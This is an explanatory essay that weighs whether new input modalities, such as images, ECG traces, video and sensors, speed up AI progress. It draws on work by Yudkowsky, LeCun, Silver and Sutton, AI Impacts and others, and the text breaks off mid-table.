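# Do new kinds of input make AI systems improve rapidly?

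## What an input modality is and what would count as rapid growth

In machine learning, a modality is a kind of input with its own source and format, such as text, images, sound, touch or radar. The large language models behind today's chatbots started with text alone. Their developers have since added images and sound, and research groups now connect similar models to heart monitors and other instruments. People disagree about whether such additions make AI systems improve rapidly. Some expect a new modality to bring quick improvement across all kinds of tasks. Others think existing inputs already carry enough information and that other factors limit progress. Still others expect new inputs to widen the range of things AI can do without much changing the pace of progress.

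The question is hard to answer partly because "new input" and "rapid" can each mean several things. Knowing how a model processes an input helps distinguish these meanings.

### From a photograph or a heartbeat to a prediction

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and uses the sequence of vectors to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The vectors don't have to come from words. To give the model a photograph, engineers need a way to turn the photograph into vectors of the right length.

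Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, handles a photograph in the usual way. Software resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the raw signal is about 2.4 million numbers. The software then cuts the picture into a 64 by 64 grid of squares called patches, 4,096 in all, each 14 by 14 pixels. This approach owes much to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which showed that a transformer, the type of neural network inside most language models, can classify images very well when it receives them as sequences of patches.

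The next step is the encoder, the part of a model that turns raw input into vectors. Gemma 3's encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), and it produces one vector per patch. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. A linear projection (multiplication by one matrix) converts the remaining 256 vectors to the width of the language model, which is 2,560 numbers in the four-billion-parameter version, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The 256 image vectors go into the prompt beside the vectors for the user's question, and the model predicts an answer token by token, as it would for text.

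This procedure loses a lot of information because it represents sixteen patches with one vector. According to the Gemma report, writing can become unreadable and small objects can disappear in large or oblong pictures, so a model that accepts photographs may still miss things that are plainly in them. To address this, Google cuts such pictures into crops and encodes each crop separately.

AI systems can process a sensor trace in much the same way. An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity through ten electrodes, which give twelve views called leads. *LEAP-LLM* (Agarwal, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with ten seconds of signal at 500 readings a second, or 60,000 numbers across the twelve leads. The software cuts each lead into 99 overlapping stretches. An encoder turns each stretch into a vector of 512 numbers, and the system adds a marker for the lead and the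 moment. Another component, which also receives the clinician's question, condenses these 1,188 vectors into 111: one summary for each lead and one for each moment. The language model uses the 111 vectors and the question to predict the answer. The summaries depend on the question. When the researchers kept the same recording but changed the question from damage in the lower wall of the heart to damage in the front wall, the weight on the leads that face the lower wall fell from 79.8% to 9.1%.

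### Attaching an encoder or training from scratch

Gemma 3 and LEAP-LLM both use late fusion, in which engineers attach a separately trained encoder to a finished language model. In native multimodal training, engineers train one model from scratch on several modalities together, often without a separate encoder. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) pass image patches through a single layer into the main network, which has to learn whatever an encoder would have supplied.

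Researchers use the term "late fusion" in different ways. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any model with a separate encoder, even one trained from scratch along with the rest of the model. Across 457 trained models, the study found no inherent advantage in having a separate encoder, and a slight disadvantage at small scale. This result is about network design and does not show how much a developer saves by starting from parts that are already trained.

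Late fusion can greatly reduce the training needed, because it uses paired data (examples in which the new input comes with related text) mainly to connect two components that already work. Agarwal and colleagues used about 1.2 million pairs of instructions and responses. *ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) used 679,112 recordings and over five million question-answer pairs, which a language model wrote from the patients' records without access to the traces. Training the encoder may take much more data. SigLIP 2, a widely known image encoder, was trained on 40 billion image-text examples, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). But developers can reuse an encoder, as Google did when it put a single one, with its parameters frozen, into three sizes of Gemma 3. Training an encoder also doesn't always require text. Both ECG groups trained theirs by hiding parts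 of the trace and having the network reconstruct them.

Native training needs large amounts of paired data from the start. The standard mixture of Shukor and colleagues was 45% captioned images, 45% documents that mix text and pictures, and only 10% plain text. Native training also has to build language ability that a finished language model would already have. On captions, Shukor's native models needed fewer than 100 billion tokens to catch up with a model that started from a finished language model, but on plain text and mixed documents they needed up to a trillion. Wu and colleagues estimated how much more total computation a mixed model needs to predict text as well as a text-only one. Their fitted curves give 4.7% more with one image-related token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more with three for every ten.

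Both methods also depend on feedback, a signal of how far an output was from the right one. The caption provides that signal for a captioned photograph, but somebody has to know what a reading from an unfamiliar instrument meant. Selivanov and colleagues had ultrasound or magnetic resonance measurements for many of their patients, so they could train the model on questions that an ECG report does not normally answer. From the ECG alone, the model detected a thickened heart wall fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77, but hardly detected a leaking pulmonary valve, with a score of 0.04. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Some developers add reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its outputs. Agarwal and colleagues cite ECG-R1, a rival system, as an example.

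### New information, recast information and more of the same

An extension gives a system information that its earlier inputs lacked, as when a cook who has only read the recipe tastes the soup. A translation puts information the system already has into another format, as when someone reads the same recipe aloud to the cook.

Adding a new modality is different from adding more data of a kind already in use. A cook may learn something new from a second cookbook, but no number of cookbooks can supply the taste of the food. *What is Multimodality?* (Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank, 2021) makes roughly this distinction. It counts an input as a new modality when it contributes information that even a much larger, though finite, amount of the old kind could not provide. By that definition, adding cat photographs to a collection of dog photographs does not add a modality, but adding an infrared camera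 to an ordinary one may, depending on the task.

Format is a poor guide to which of these is happening. A screenshot of a text file contains the same words as the file, yet a program needs quite different methods to extract them. New information can also arrive as ordinary text. *Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that writes an ECG as a string of letters, with lowercase for the height of the signal and uppercase for elapsed time, and passes the string to an unmodified language model. If the model had no other data about the patient's heart, the information is new, so this is an extension even though nobody built an encoder. The formal treatment of the distinction uses information theory, but the working question is whether the system could have obtained the information from what it already had.

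### How researchers measure a gain

The usual measure during training is loss, the error of a model's predictions. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Researchers average the loss over many tokens.

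A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Shukor and colleagues use a common form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to many training runs. For native models without a separate encoder, β was about 0.335, which means that doubling the data shrinks the last term by about a fifth. The gains are steady, but each further gain of the same size takes more data than the one before.

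Lower loss is useful as a means to better performance on practical tasks, and Shukor and colleagues leave open how far their laws carry over to such tasks. Researchers measure that performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. To find out which part of a system a score depends on, they run an ablation, in which they remove one component or input and measure how much performance drops. Without the component that summarises each moment across the leads, LEAP-LLM's accuracy on one ECG benchmark fell from 85.2% to 56.0%. Ablating an input tests whether the model uses the signal at all or relies on what it has learned about typical patients. For patients with damage in the lower heart wall, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the vectors of the relevant leads with averages from the whole dataset, and the likelihood of the correct answer dropped by 50.5%. Doing the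 same to the leads facing the front wall lowered it by only 6.8%. In a cruder check, Selivanov and colleagues fed their model random noise instead of an ECG, and its answers stopped making clinical sense.

### Three claims in one phrase

"New inputs bring rapid growth" can mean that ability jumps on tasks that use the new input, which is the easiest version of the claim to support. On the ECG benchmark just mentioned, Agarwal and colleagues report 49.2% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, and 87.9% for the better version of LEAP-LLM. The gap reflects LEAP-LLM's million specialised training examples as well as its better route for the signal. Isolating the effect of the input would require comparing two systems with the same training effort, one with the signal and one without. Even a large difference would only show improvement on heart-related tasks.

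Rapid growth can also mean that ability jumps on tasks that do not use the new input. When training on the new modality causes such a gain, it is called transfer, and the evidence for it has to come from tests in the old format. Wu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same 250 billion tokens of text, and trained some of them on an additional 75 billion multimodal tokens. The models that had trained on images did better on text-only questions about mazes and maps, and the gap was wider for larger models. But the transfer was narrow, as the two groups differed little on average across sixteen text benchmarks. The multimodal models also received more computation, so the gain may not have come entirely from the images.

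On the strongest reading, rapid growth means that a new input brings a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Establishing this takes a series of results from before and after the input arrived, long enough to show that the slope changed. It also takes some reason to think the input caused the change, rather than the larger budgets or better methods that tend to arrive at the same time. A single comparison between two models is not enough, whichever tasks it uses. Scaling laws offer partial evidence, because a one-off gain would lower the curve of loss against computation, while a lasting one should make it steeper. Shukor and colleagues found that loss falls with computation raised to the power −0.049 in their native multimodal models, against −0.048 for the text-only GPT-3. These figures show no sign of a steeper curve, but they come from different data and neither measures progress per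 calendar year.

### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offers a useful yardstick for rapid growth in its essay *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks). The group calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure well above the level expected from past progress. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. In its chart of computer chess, the 2007 jump equaled a bit over five years of earlier progress.

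Take some invented numbers. Scores on a test with no upper limit have gone 40, 44, 48, 52, so four points a year, and the forecast for next year is 56. A system with a new input then scores 72. That is 16 points above the forecast, and at four points a year the discontinuity is four years. What happens afterwards decides whether the pace has changed as well:

| Invented scores | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
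|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 52 | 56 | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| One jump, then the old pace | 52 | 72 | 76 | 80 | 84 |
| No jump, but a faster pace | 52 | 62 | 72 | 82 | 92 |

After one year, the jump looks much larger than the gain from the faster pace. By the third year, the gain from the faster pace is larger, and the difference keeps growing.

Whether growth counts as rapid also depends on how one extends the old trend. For example, after yearly scores of 10, 20 and 40, a score of 80 the next year is on trend if one expects scores to double every year, but a year ahead if one expects them to rise by 20 points a year. AI Impacts says it chooses between such curves by judgment.

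Measuring a jump in years of past progress doesn't work when the score starts from zero. Suppose a test asks for written answers about photographs. Systems that cannot accept photographs score 0 every year, and the first one that can scores 60. Past progress was zero points a year, so the jump equals an infinite number of years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases because every measure that starts at zero must leave zero at some point, such as the number of scooters of a particular brand on the first day of production. An abrupt start can even hide gradual improvement. In one case from AI Impacts' survey of past technologies, planes had been getting faster for years before they had the range to cross the Atlantic, so they took the speed record from ships as soon as they could make the crossing.

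A technology may be important from its first version, but AI Impacts argues that if so, some broader measure with a history of its own should jump too. In the invented case, that measure could be the share of insurance claims that software assesses correctly, with or without photographs. Suppose the share was 30%, 33% and 36% in successive years, so the forecast is 39%, but with photographs it reaches 45%. This is an infinite jump on the photograph test, but on insurance claims it is only two years of progress beyond the forecast. There might be no jump on a test of text-only reasoning, and only a result on that test would bear on general ability.

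## The case that new inputs bring rapid gains

People who expect rapid gains from new inputs give different reasons. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that an AI with a sense built for program code could outdo human programmers. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that children learn more about the world from sight than the largest chatbots learn from text. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, think the big gains will come when AI systems act in the world and learn from the results.

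### A sense for program code

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a mind as five levels, each built on the one below: code (or neurons), sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky uses "modality" to mean both a kind of input and the machinery that processes it, which does roughly what an encoder does in a modern model. In human vision, the first layers of this machinery pick out contrasts between light and dark, later layers pick out edges and movement, and areas further into the brain recognise objects. An earlier mailing-list post, *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000), describes the general pattern as noticing low-level, then mid-level, then high-level features.

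He argues that these layers exist to make the same thing look the same under different conditions. His main example is colour. Measurements of daylight in 622 conditions showed that it varies in only three independent ways, while the surfaces of natural objects vary in five to seven. Human eyes have three colour channels, which are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart but exactly enough to correct for the lighting, so a lemon looks the same yellow at noon and at sunset.

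Yudkowsky wanted to do the same for software. For example, one program might compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, by calling itself, while another runs a loop. Their texts look quite different. A human programmer can read both line by line and reason out that they do the same job, but loses track in a long program. An AI with a "codic cortex" would see the two as one algorithm, much as a person recognizes a chess pawn whether it stands upright or leans. It would also perceive a missing safety check directly. Yudkowsky suggested that programmers could build the lower layers by running each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, and using the results as a picture of what the line does.

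He expected a large advantage from this because humans, who evolved to see objects, have no such sense and understand code only through slow, deliberate reasoning. He thought an AI with a sense for code might program better than people even if its general intelligence were still fairly primitive. He listed new sensory modalities first among the probable advantages of other minds over human ones. The list ends with recursive self-enhancement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the improved design to make further improvements. An AI that was unusually good at programming would have a head start on that.

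The argument supports two of the kinds of rapid growth described earlier. It directly supports a jump on tasks that use the new sense, in this case programming. It supports a lasting rise in the rate of progress only if better programming also leads to better AI and each improvement makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky was also cautious about timing. He named code as the hardest of three modalities one might try to build for a very early AI, after billiard balls and the board game Go, but elsewhere in the same paper he thought it was probably out of reach in the early stages.

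A sense for code is closer to a translation of information the AI already has than to a source of new information. The AI already has the program, and the codic cortex recasts it in a form that is easier to think about. Even test runs add nothing from outside, because the program and its inputs already determine the results. The forum post *Sensory modality for code*, an attempt to work out what Yudkowsky had in mind, gives the example of a robot football match filmed from above. Software finds unusual pixels, groups them by colour, recognises the tops of the robots and works out where each robot is on the field. This reduces a large image to a short list of positions, but it discards too much, such as the robots' texture, to be good compression. The author prefers to call it a translation from the language of images into the language the AI thinks in. For code, the equivalent might be to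 replace a group of lines with a box that states what they do, then to replace groups of boxes in the same way. The author says they do not know how a program would work out the labels.

Sceptics in the forum's discussion doubted that code allows this kind of summary. Vision can safely ignore most detail because one square foot of a wall is much like the next, but a single wrong bit can completely change what a program does. Labelling some code "finds prime numbers" is easy, but telling a correct prime-finder from a faulty one takes close inspection, which is ordinary reasoning rather than perception. They also pointed out that no general method can settle many questions programmers care about, such as whether a program will ever stop.

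The usual reply to the objection about general methods is that a sense does not have to work on everything. Human vision works on the kinds of scenes people encounter and would be useless on random dots. Yudkowsky had already made this point, and warned that a sense that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be extracting the wrong information. People write programs in familiar patterns, so a quick impression could often be right, and careful reasoning could check it. This answers the objection, but the checking is still necessary, so the gain would be smaller where errors are subtle.

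More recent evidence supports the idea of fast machine programmers, but not the idea that they need a new sense. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), cites AI systems that moved a 500,000-line code base from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Language models take in code as tokens, like any other text. Training may have given them layers of code features much like those Yudkowsky wanted someone to design. If so, he was right that such features are valuable, but the models learned them from an input they already had.

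Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) extends the argument from code to any subject. Sotala treats a new sense as a special case of a new mental module, a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information. Many problems in computer science are intractable in general, but algorithms can solve particular cases easily by exploiting their regularities. A mind that could design its own modules might therefore outperform biological minds in one field after another, even on equal hardware. Sotala adds that improving the module that designs other modules would have a disproportionate effect, and this is the part of his argument that bears on the rate of progress. He calls the idea of new senses for other fields speculative. Like Yudkowsky's, his argument rests mostly on processing information well and would apply even if no new information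 came in.

### Counting what a child sees

LeCun thinks sight really extends what an AI system can learn from, because it carries information that text leaves out. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026 that all the text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, where a byte is about one letter of English. Reading it would take one person about 400,000 years. He said a four-year-old has already taken in about the same amount through vision alone.

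The figure of 10^14 bytes is plausible. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day will have been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, by the age of four. To reach 10^14 bytes, the eyes would have to deliver about 1.7 million bytes a second. Yudkowsky gives the optic nerve about a million fibres, so for two eyes this is a little under one byte per fibre per second. The reading time is also plausible, since it requires someone reading for eight hours a day to read 24 bytes, or about four English words, a second. At roughly four bytes a token, 10^14 bytes of text is 25 trillion tokens.

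The optic nerve's data rate is the least certain number, and some estimates are as low as one megabit (a million bits) a second. The total also depends on whether one counts at the around 105 million light-sensitive cells in each retina or at the million nerve fibres they feed.

| What one counts | Bytes in four years |
|---|---|
| Optic nerves, 1 megabit a second | 7 × 10^12 |
| Optic nerves, 10 megabits a second | 7 × 10^13 |
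| Optic nerves, one byte per fibre per second | 1.2 × 10^14 |
| Light-sensitive cells, one byte per cell per second | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| All the text on the internet, according to LeCun | 10^14 |

Based on the figures for the optic nerves, the child's total is between 7% and 120% of the text. LeCun's comparison therefore holds at the higher rates, but at the lowest rate it overstates the child's total by a factor of about 14.

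Useful information is harder to measure than bytes. At one byte per fibre per second, an hour spent looking at a blank wall counts as 7.2 billion bytes. An hour of reading at the speed above is about 86,000 bytes, and most people would learn more from the book. LeCun accepts that video is highly redundant, but reasonably replies that a learner that predicts what comes next needs some redundancy, because there would be no pattern to learn if each moment were unrelated to the one before. He claims that the patterns in video are the ones that matter for understanding gravity, motion and the behaviour of objects.

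But much of what is left after removing the redundancy is also useless. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next video frame. If a camera pans across a room, the model cannot predict what will come into view, and training it to predict every pixel makes it produce a blurry average. LeCun's own method, JEPA, trains an encoder to drop unpredictable details and makes its predictions from what remains. If most of the bytes must be discarded before learning can work, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

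Image encoders offer another way to check LeCun's calculation. If SigLIP 2's 40 billion training images were only 256 by 256 pixels, at three bytes a pixel, they would come to about 8 × 10^15 bytes. That is about eighty times LeCun's figure for the child, and would still be eight times as much after tenfold compression. Yet nobody would say that SigLIP 2 understands the physical world as well as a four-year-old. LeCun could answer that captioned still images are a poor substitute for years of continuous video, and he may well be right, but his argument would then depend on the kind of data rather than the amount. People born blind also receive none of this visual data, yet they grow up to reason as well as anyone else.

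The better evidence for LeCun's view comes from models trained on video. V-JEPA 2, from his former laboratory at Meta, was trained on unlabeled video. According to the research abstract in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the researchers trained it further on less than 62 hours of robot footage, then used it to control robot arms in two laboratories. The arms picked up and placed objects even though none of the training data came from the robots in those laboratories. This is evidence of a quick gain on tasks that use the new input, but not of transfer to other tasks or a faster rate of progress.

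LeCun himself expects more than that. He does not think language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and he points to the lack of fully self-driving cars and household robots as evidence that something basic is missing. He wants a world model, which he described in a talk reported by Brown University (2026) as a system that predicts how the world will change after an imagined action. He said building one will take images, video, audio and scientific data. But he does not think cutting video into patches and feeding them to a language model is enough, because people have tried this and, in his view, it doesn't work very well. His prediction is therefore about new inputs combined with a new way of training. If such a model improved rapidly, researchers would still have to find out how much of the improvement came from the video.

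His definition also includes actions, as does his account of how children learn. In the conversation with James Manyika, he describes eight-month-old babies who repeatedly throw their toys off a high chair and watch them fall. At six months, babies usually haven't worked out that everything falls, but by ten months they have. They receive a stream of images, as in the byte count, but they also choose what to try next.

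### Learning from the results of actions

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system that imitates human work can become competent at most things but is unlikely to go far beyond the people it learns from. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They also argue that the best human data is running out. A system that learns from its own actions has a growing supply of data, because as it improves it can attempt harder things and learn from those.

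They want future systems to differ from today's chatbots in four ways. A system would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, while a chatbot mostly handles short conversations and carries little from one to the next. It would act through software, sensors and machines as well as dialogue. Its rewards would come from measured results, whereas human raters now often judge an answer before anyone has tried it. It would plan by predicting the consequences of its own actions, without having to imitate human reasoning.

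The point about rewards is probably the most important. A rater who reads a cake recipe can reward it only if it already seems good, while someone who eats the cake can report that a strange recipe worked. Silver and Sutton think that relying on raters limits a system's performance, because it can't discover strategies that the raters don't appreciate. By the same argument, they say, a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by running experiments and observing the results, often with new instruments.

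Their examples make it possible to separate the contribution of new senses from that of acting and getting feedback:

| System | New sense | What it does | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (exists) | None | Writes mathematical proofs | A program that checks proofs |
| Coding assistants (exist) | None | Write and run code | The result of running it |
| Language tutor (proposed) | None | Teaches a student over months | Exam results |
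| Health assistant (proposed) | Wearable sensors | Recommends changes in habits | Heart rate, sleep, activity |
| Science agent (proposed) | Environmental sensors, a telescope | Plans and runs experiments | Measurements such as carbon dioxide levels |

Neither of the two systems that already exist, AlphaProof and AlphaZero, has a new sense. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by testing its attempts with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its inputs stayed in the same format throughout, but it could now find out whether its attempts had worked. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself.

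New senses are a secondary part of the argument. A health assistant without access to a person's sleep or heart rate cannot notice when its advice fails or learn from the failure, so each new sensor increases the number of goals on which a system can get feedback. The sensor is necessary for those goals, but a system that received only the readings, and never observed the effects of its own advice, would miss most of the benefit that Silver and Sutton describe. Genewein and colleagues make the related point that watching someone else's experience can be insufficient for learning to make decisions, because it may not reveal what caused what.

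One could test this by training four versions of a system with equal effort, one for each combination of having or lacking the new sense and being able or unable to act and see the results. Silver and Sutton's essay includes no such comparison because it states what they expect.

Silver and Sutton's argument gives the best reason in this section to expect a lasting rise in the rate of progress, because a better system produces better data, which improves the system again. But this loop may run much more slowly when the feedback comes from the physical world. A proof checker can judge millions of attempts because it works at the speed of a computer, while a wearable sensor needs a whole night to record one night's sleep. Copies of a system could collect more data by advising many people at once, but it would still take weeks to see whether the advice had helped each person. Silver and Sutton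 concede that earlier systems of this type did very well in simulations with clear rewards but never progressed to the open-ended problems of the real world. They think today's more general models make that possible.

Their premise that progress from human data was slowing in 2025 also needs some qualification. Genewein and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence, which found that performance on many benchmarks has improved faster in recent years. Both claims can be true if more of the recent progress came from trial and error. In that case, the recent record would be evidence that feedback speeds up progress, but it would not show what new senses can add.

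### Faster input

Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might develop after it reaches roughly human-level ability. Their table lists six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, starting with input and output speed. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds. The authors expect that, with suitable sensors and machinery, AI systems could interact with the physical world at a similarly high and growing rate. The other advantages are faster internal processing, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and the sharing of experience between copies.

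This claim is more limited than the others because it concerns how fast information can enter and leave a system and does not require any new kind of information. Faster input could support a jump on tasks where human senses are too slow or too few, such as watching thousands of instruments at once. Combined with copying and sharing, it could also let many systems learn from what one of them has observed. The claim gives less support to a lasting rise in the rate of progress. Genewein and colleagues describe all six advantages as growing with computing power, so input speed would improve along with the trend in computing. They estimate that trend at about tenfold a year, from better chips (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). They do not list new senses among these factors, or among the four main routes they discuss from human-level AI to something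 far beyond it: more scale, new AI methods, large groups of cooperating systems, and AI that improves AI.

They also include an opposing argument from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People can take in and communicate very little compared with what their brains can process. Lawrence thinks this forces them to build compact models of the world and of each other to predict and plan from so little information. A machine that can take in almost everything may not have to do this, and might never learn to form good abstractions. Genewein and colleagues think training on human writing has already given AI models some grasp of human abstractions, but they are not sure it is enough to solve the problem.

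## The case that existing inputs already carry enough

People who doubt that new inputs matter much often argue that any mind extracts only a little of the information in the inputs it already has. If a better thinker could learn far more from the same photographs and text, progress would depend mainly on better thinking. Yudkowsky wrote the best-known defence of this view, though he also wanted to give AI a sense for program code. The two ideas are compatible because this sense was a better way to read programs the AI already had.

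### Physics from three frames of video

Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* (2008) is mostly a short story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, astronomers notice that each second one star becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of 256. They record the changes as a string of bits. After five hours the string starts to repeat approximately, and people realise that it describes a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each cell. The whole grid is about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is roughly a fifth of the raw pixel data in one photograph prepared for Gemma 3.

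Then the stars stop flickering for ten years. Two theories remain: the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, or a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by fixed rules. To guard against theories that only fit after the fact, the scientists show gifted students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives, it fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and none of the leading automaton theories. The scientists have to revise their physics heavily after the third grid, but the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The grids are frames of a film from another universe. The aliens who send it are not very bright, and ten years on Earth are a few thousandths of a second for them.

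The humans in the story stand in for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky claims that such an AI, watching a falling apple through a webcam, would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's mechanics higher. He adds that it might even guess the theory from one frame showing a bent blade of grass. A summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes the milder claim that a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Measuring an acceleration directly takes at least three frames, since two give one speed and a third shows whether the speed has changed.

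Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what anyone can deduce, but thinks people badly misjudge where the limit lies. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore identify one possibility among about a million equally likely ones, and half a megabyte could distinguish among vastly more. He compares reasoners with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every explanation a computer could run. The method gives each explanation a starting weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, then adjusts the weights as data arrives. No real machine can carry this out in full, and Yudkowsky argues that even his fictional physicists come nowhere near it.

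### Many theories fit a falling apple

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The reply accepts that a first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds, and that a second could suggest the apple is a solid object in three dimensions. If the apple has turned slightly between the images, a clever observer could notice that markings near the middle have moved further than those near the edge, and that some have disappeared on one side while new ones have appeared on the other.

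But the returns soon diminish. Once an AI has seen twenty frames of an apple falling at constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost no information. Higher resolution doesn't necessarily help either, because even a 400-megapixel photograph can contain very little information about the world.

The frames also fit many theories. The apple may fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything equally, or because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. Two apples falling side by side look like evidence against it, since they don't visibly move towards each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple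 about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Simplicity can narrow the field where the frames cannot. Suppose that theory A takes a bits to write down and theory B takes b bits. Under Solomonoff's weighting, after data D, their relative odds are:

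P(A|D) / P(B|D) = 2^(b−a) × P(D|A) / P(D|B)

The first factor on the right depends only on the lengths of the theories, and the second on how well each predicts the data. If A is 1,000 bits long, B is 1,010, and both predict the frames equally well, A is favored by 1,024 to 1. More frames don't change that ratio as long as both theories predict them equally well. B can overtake A only if someone is able to make an observation that B predicts much better.

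This weighting helps Yudkowsky's argument somewhat. For example, titotal asks why gravity should weaken with the square of distance and not the cube. An influence that spreads out evenly in three-dimensional space does weaken with the square, so that version starts out more probable before anyone measures anything. General relativity may also be less complicated than it looks, because its equations are short for someone who already knows the mathematics of curved space. But a full explanation of the video must also describe the camera, the apple and the planet. For a video of one apple, "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate" explains the fall equally well with a much shorter description.

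The accelerating spaceship is an interesting rival hypothesis because Einstein started general relativity from the fact that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a closed room. A very good thinker who noticed that the video fits both explanations might go on to consider his theory, so Yudkowsky's claim about which hypotheses the AI would consider is at least plausible. But the video could not establish that the theory was true. Astronomers did that with the right kind of observation, such as the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree) as it passes the sun. titotal makes a similar point by using computer-generated pictures of the apple and grass in the reply, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

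Even Yudkowsky's fictional humans use more than the film. They eventually persuade the aliens to give them internet access, read a handful of alien physics papers, and learn more from the experiments they describe than the aliens had. Then they send instructions to alien laboratories. The story is therefore a better argument about existing AI systems than the falling apple is, because those systems have already read the results of a great many human experiments.

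Genewein and colleagues offer a thought experiment against this view, in which a modern model trains on the usual amount of text, but none of it contains science from Newton onwards. They think it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. To get past it, AI systems might have to form new concepts from raw sensor data and test them only as fast as physical experiments allow.

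The imagined model could fail because it lacked evidence or because it didn't make use of the evidence it had. Newton relied heavily on astronomical measurements that other people had made, so much of the evidence for his theory of gravity was available to a reader of the time. A model that missed the theory would have failed to use its input. Quantum mechanics grew out of later measurements, such as those of the light given off by hot objects. A reader without them might have invented the mathematics but could not have found out that it described atoms. Nobody knows how many undiscovered theories are supported by evidence that today's AI already has, and how many depend on new measurements.

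### Narrow channels and good abstractions

Neil Lawrence's argument, mentioned earlier, suggests that more input could even remove a reason to think well. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an "embodiment factor" as the rate at which something computes divided by the rate at which it can communicate. His rough figures are:

| | Desktop computer | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, operations a second | 10^10 | 10^18 (very uncertain) |
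| Communication, bits a second | 10^9 | 10^2 |
| Embodiment factor | 10 | 10^16 |

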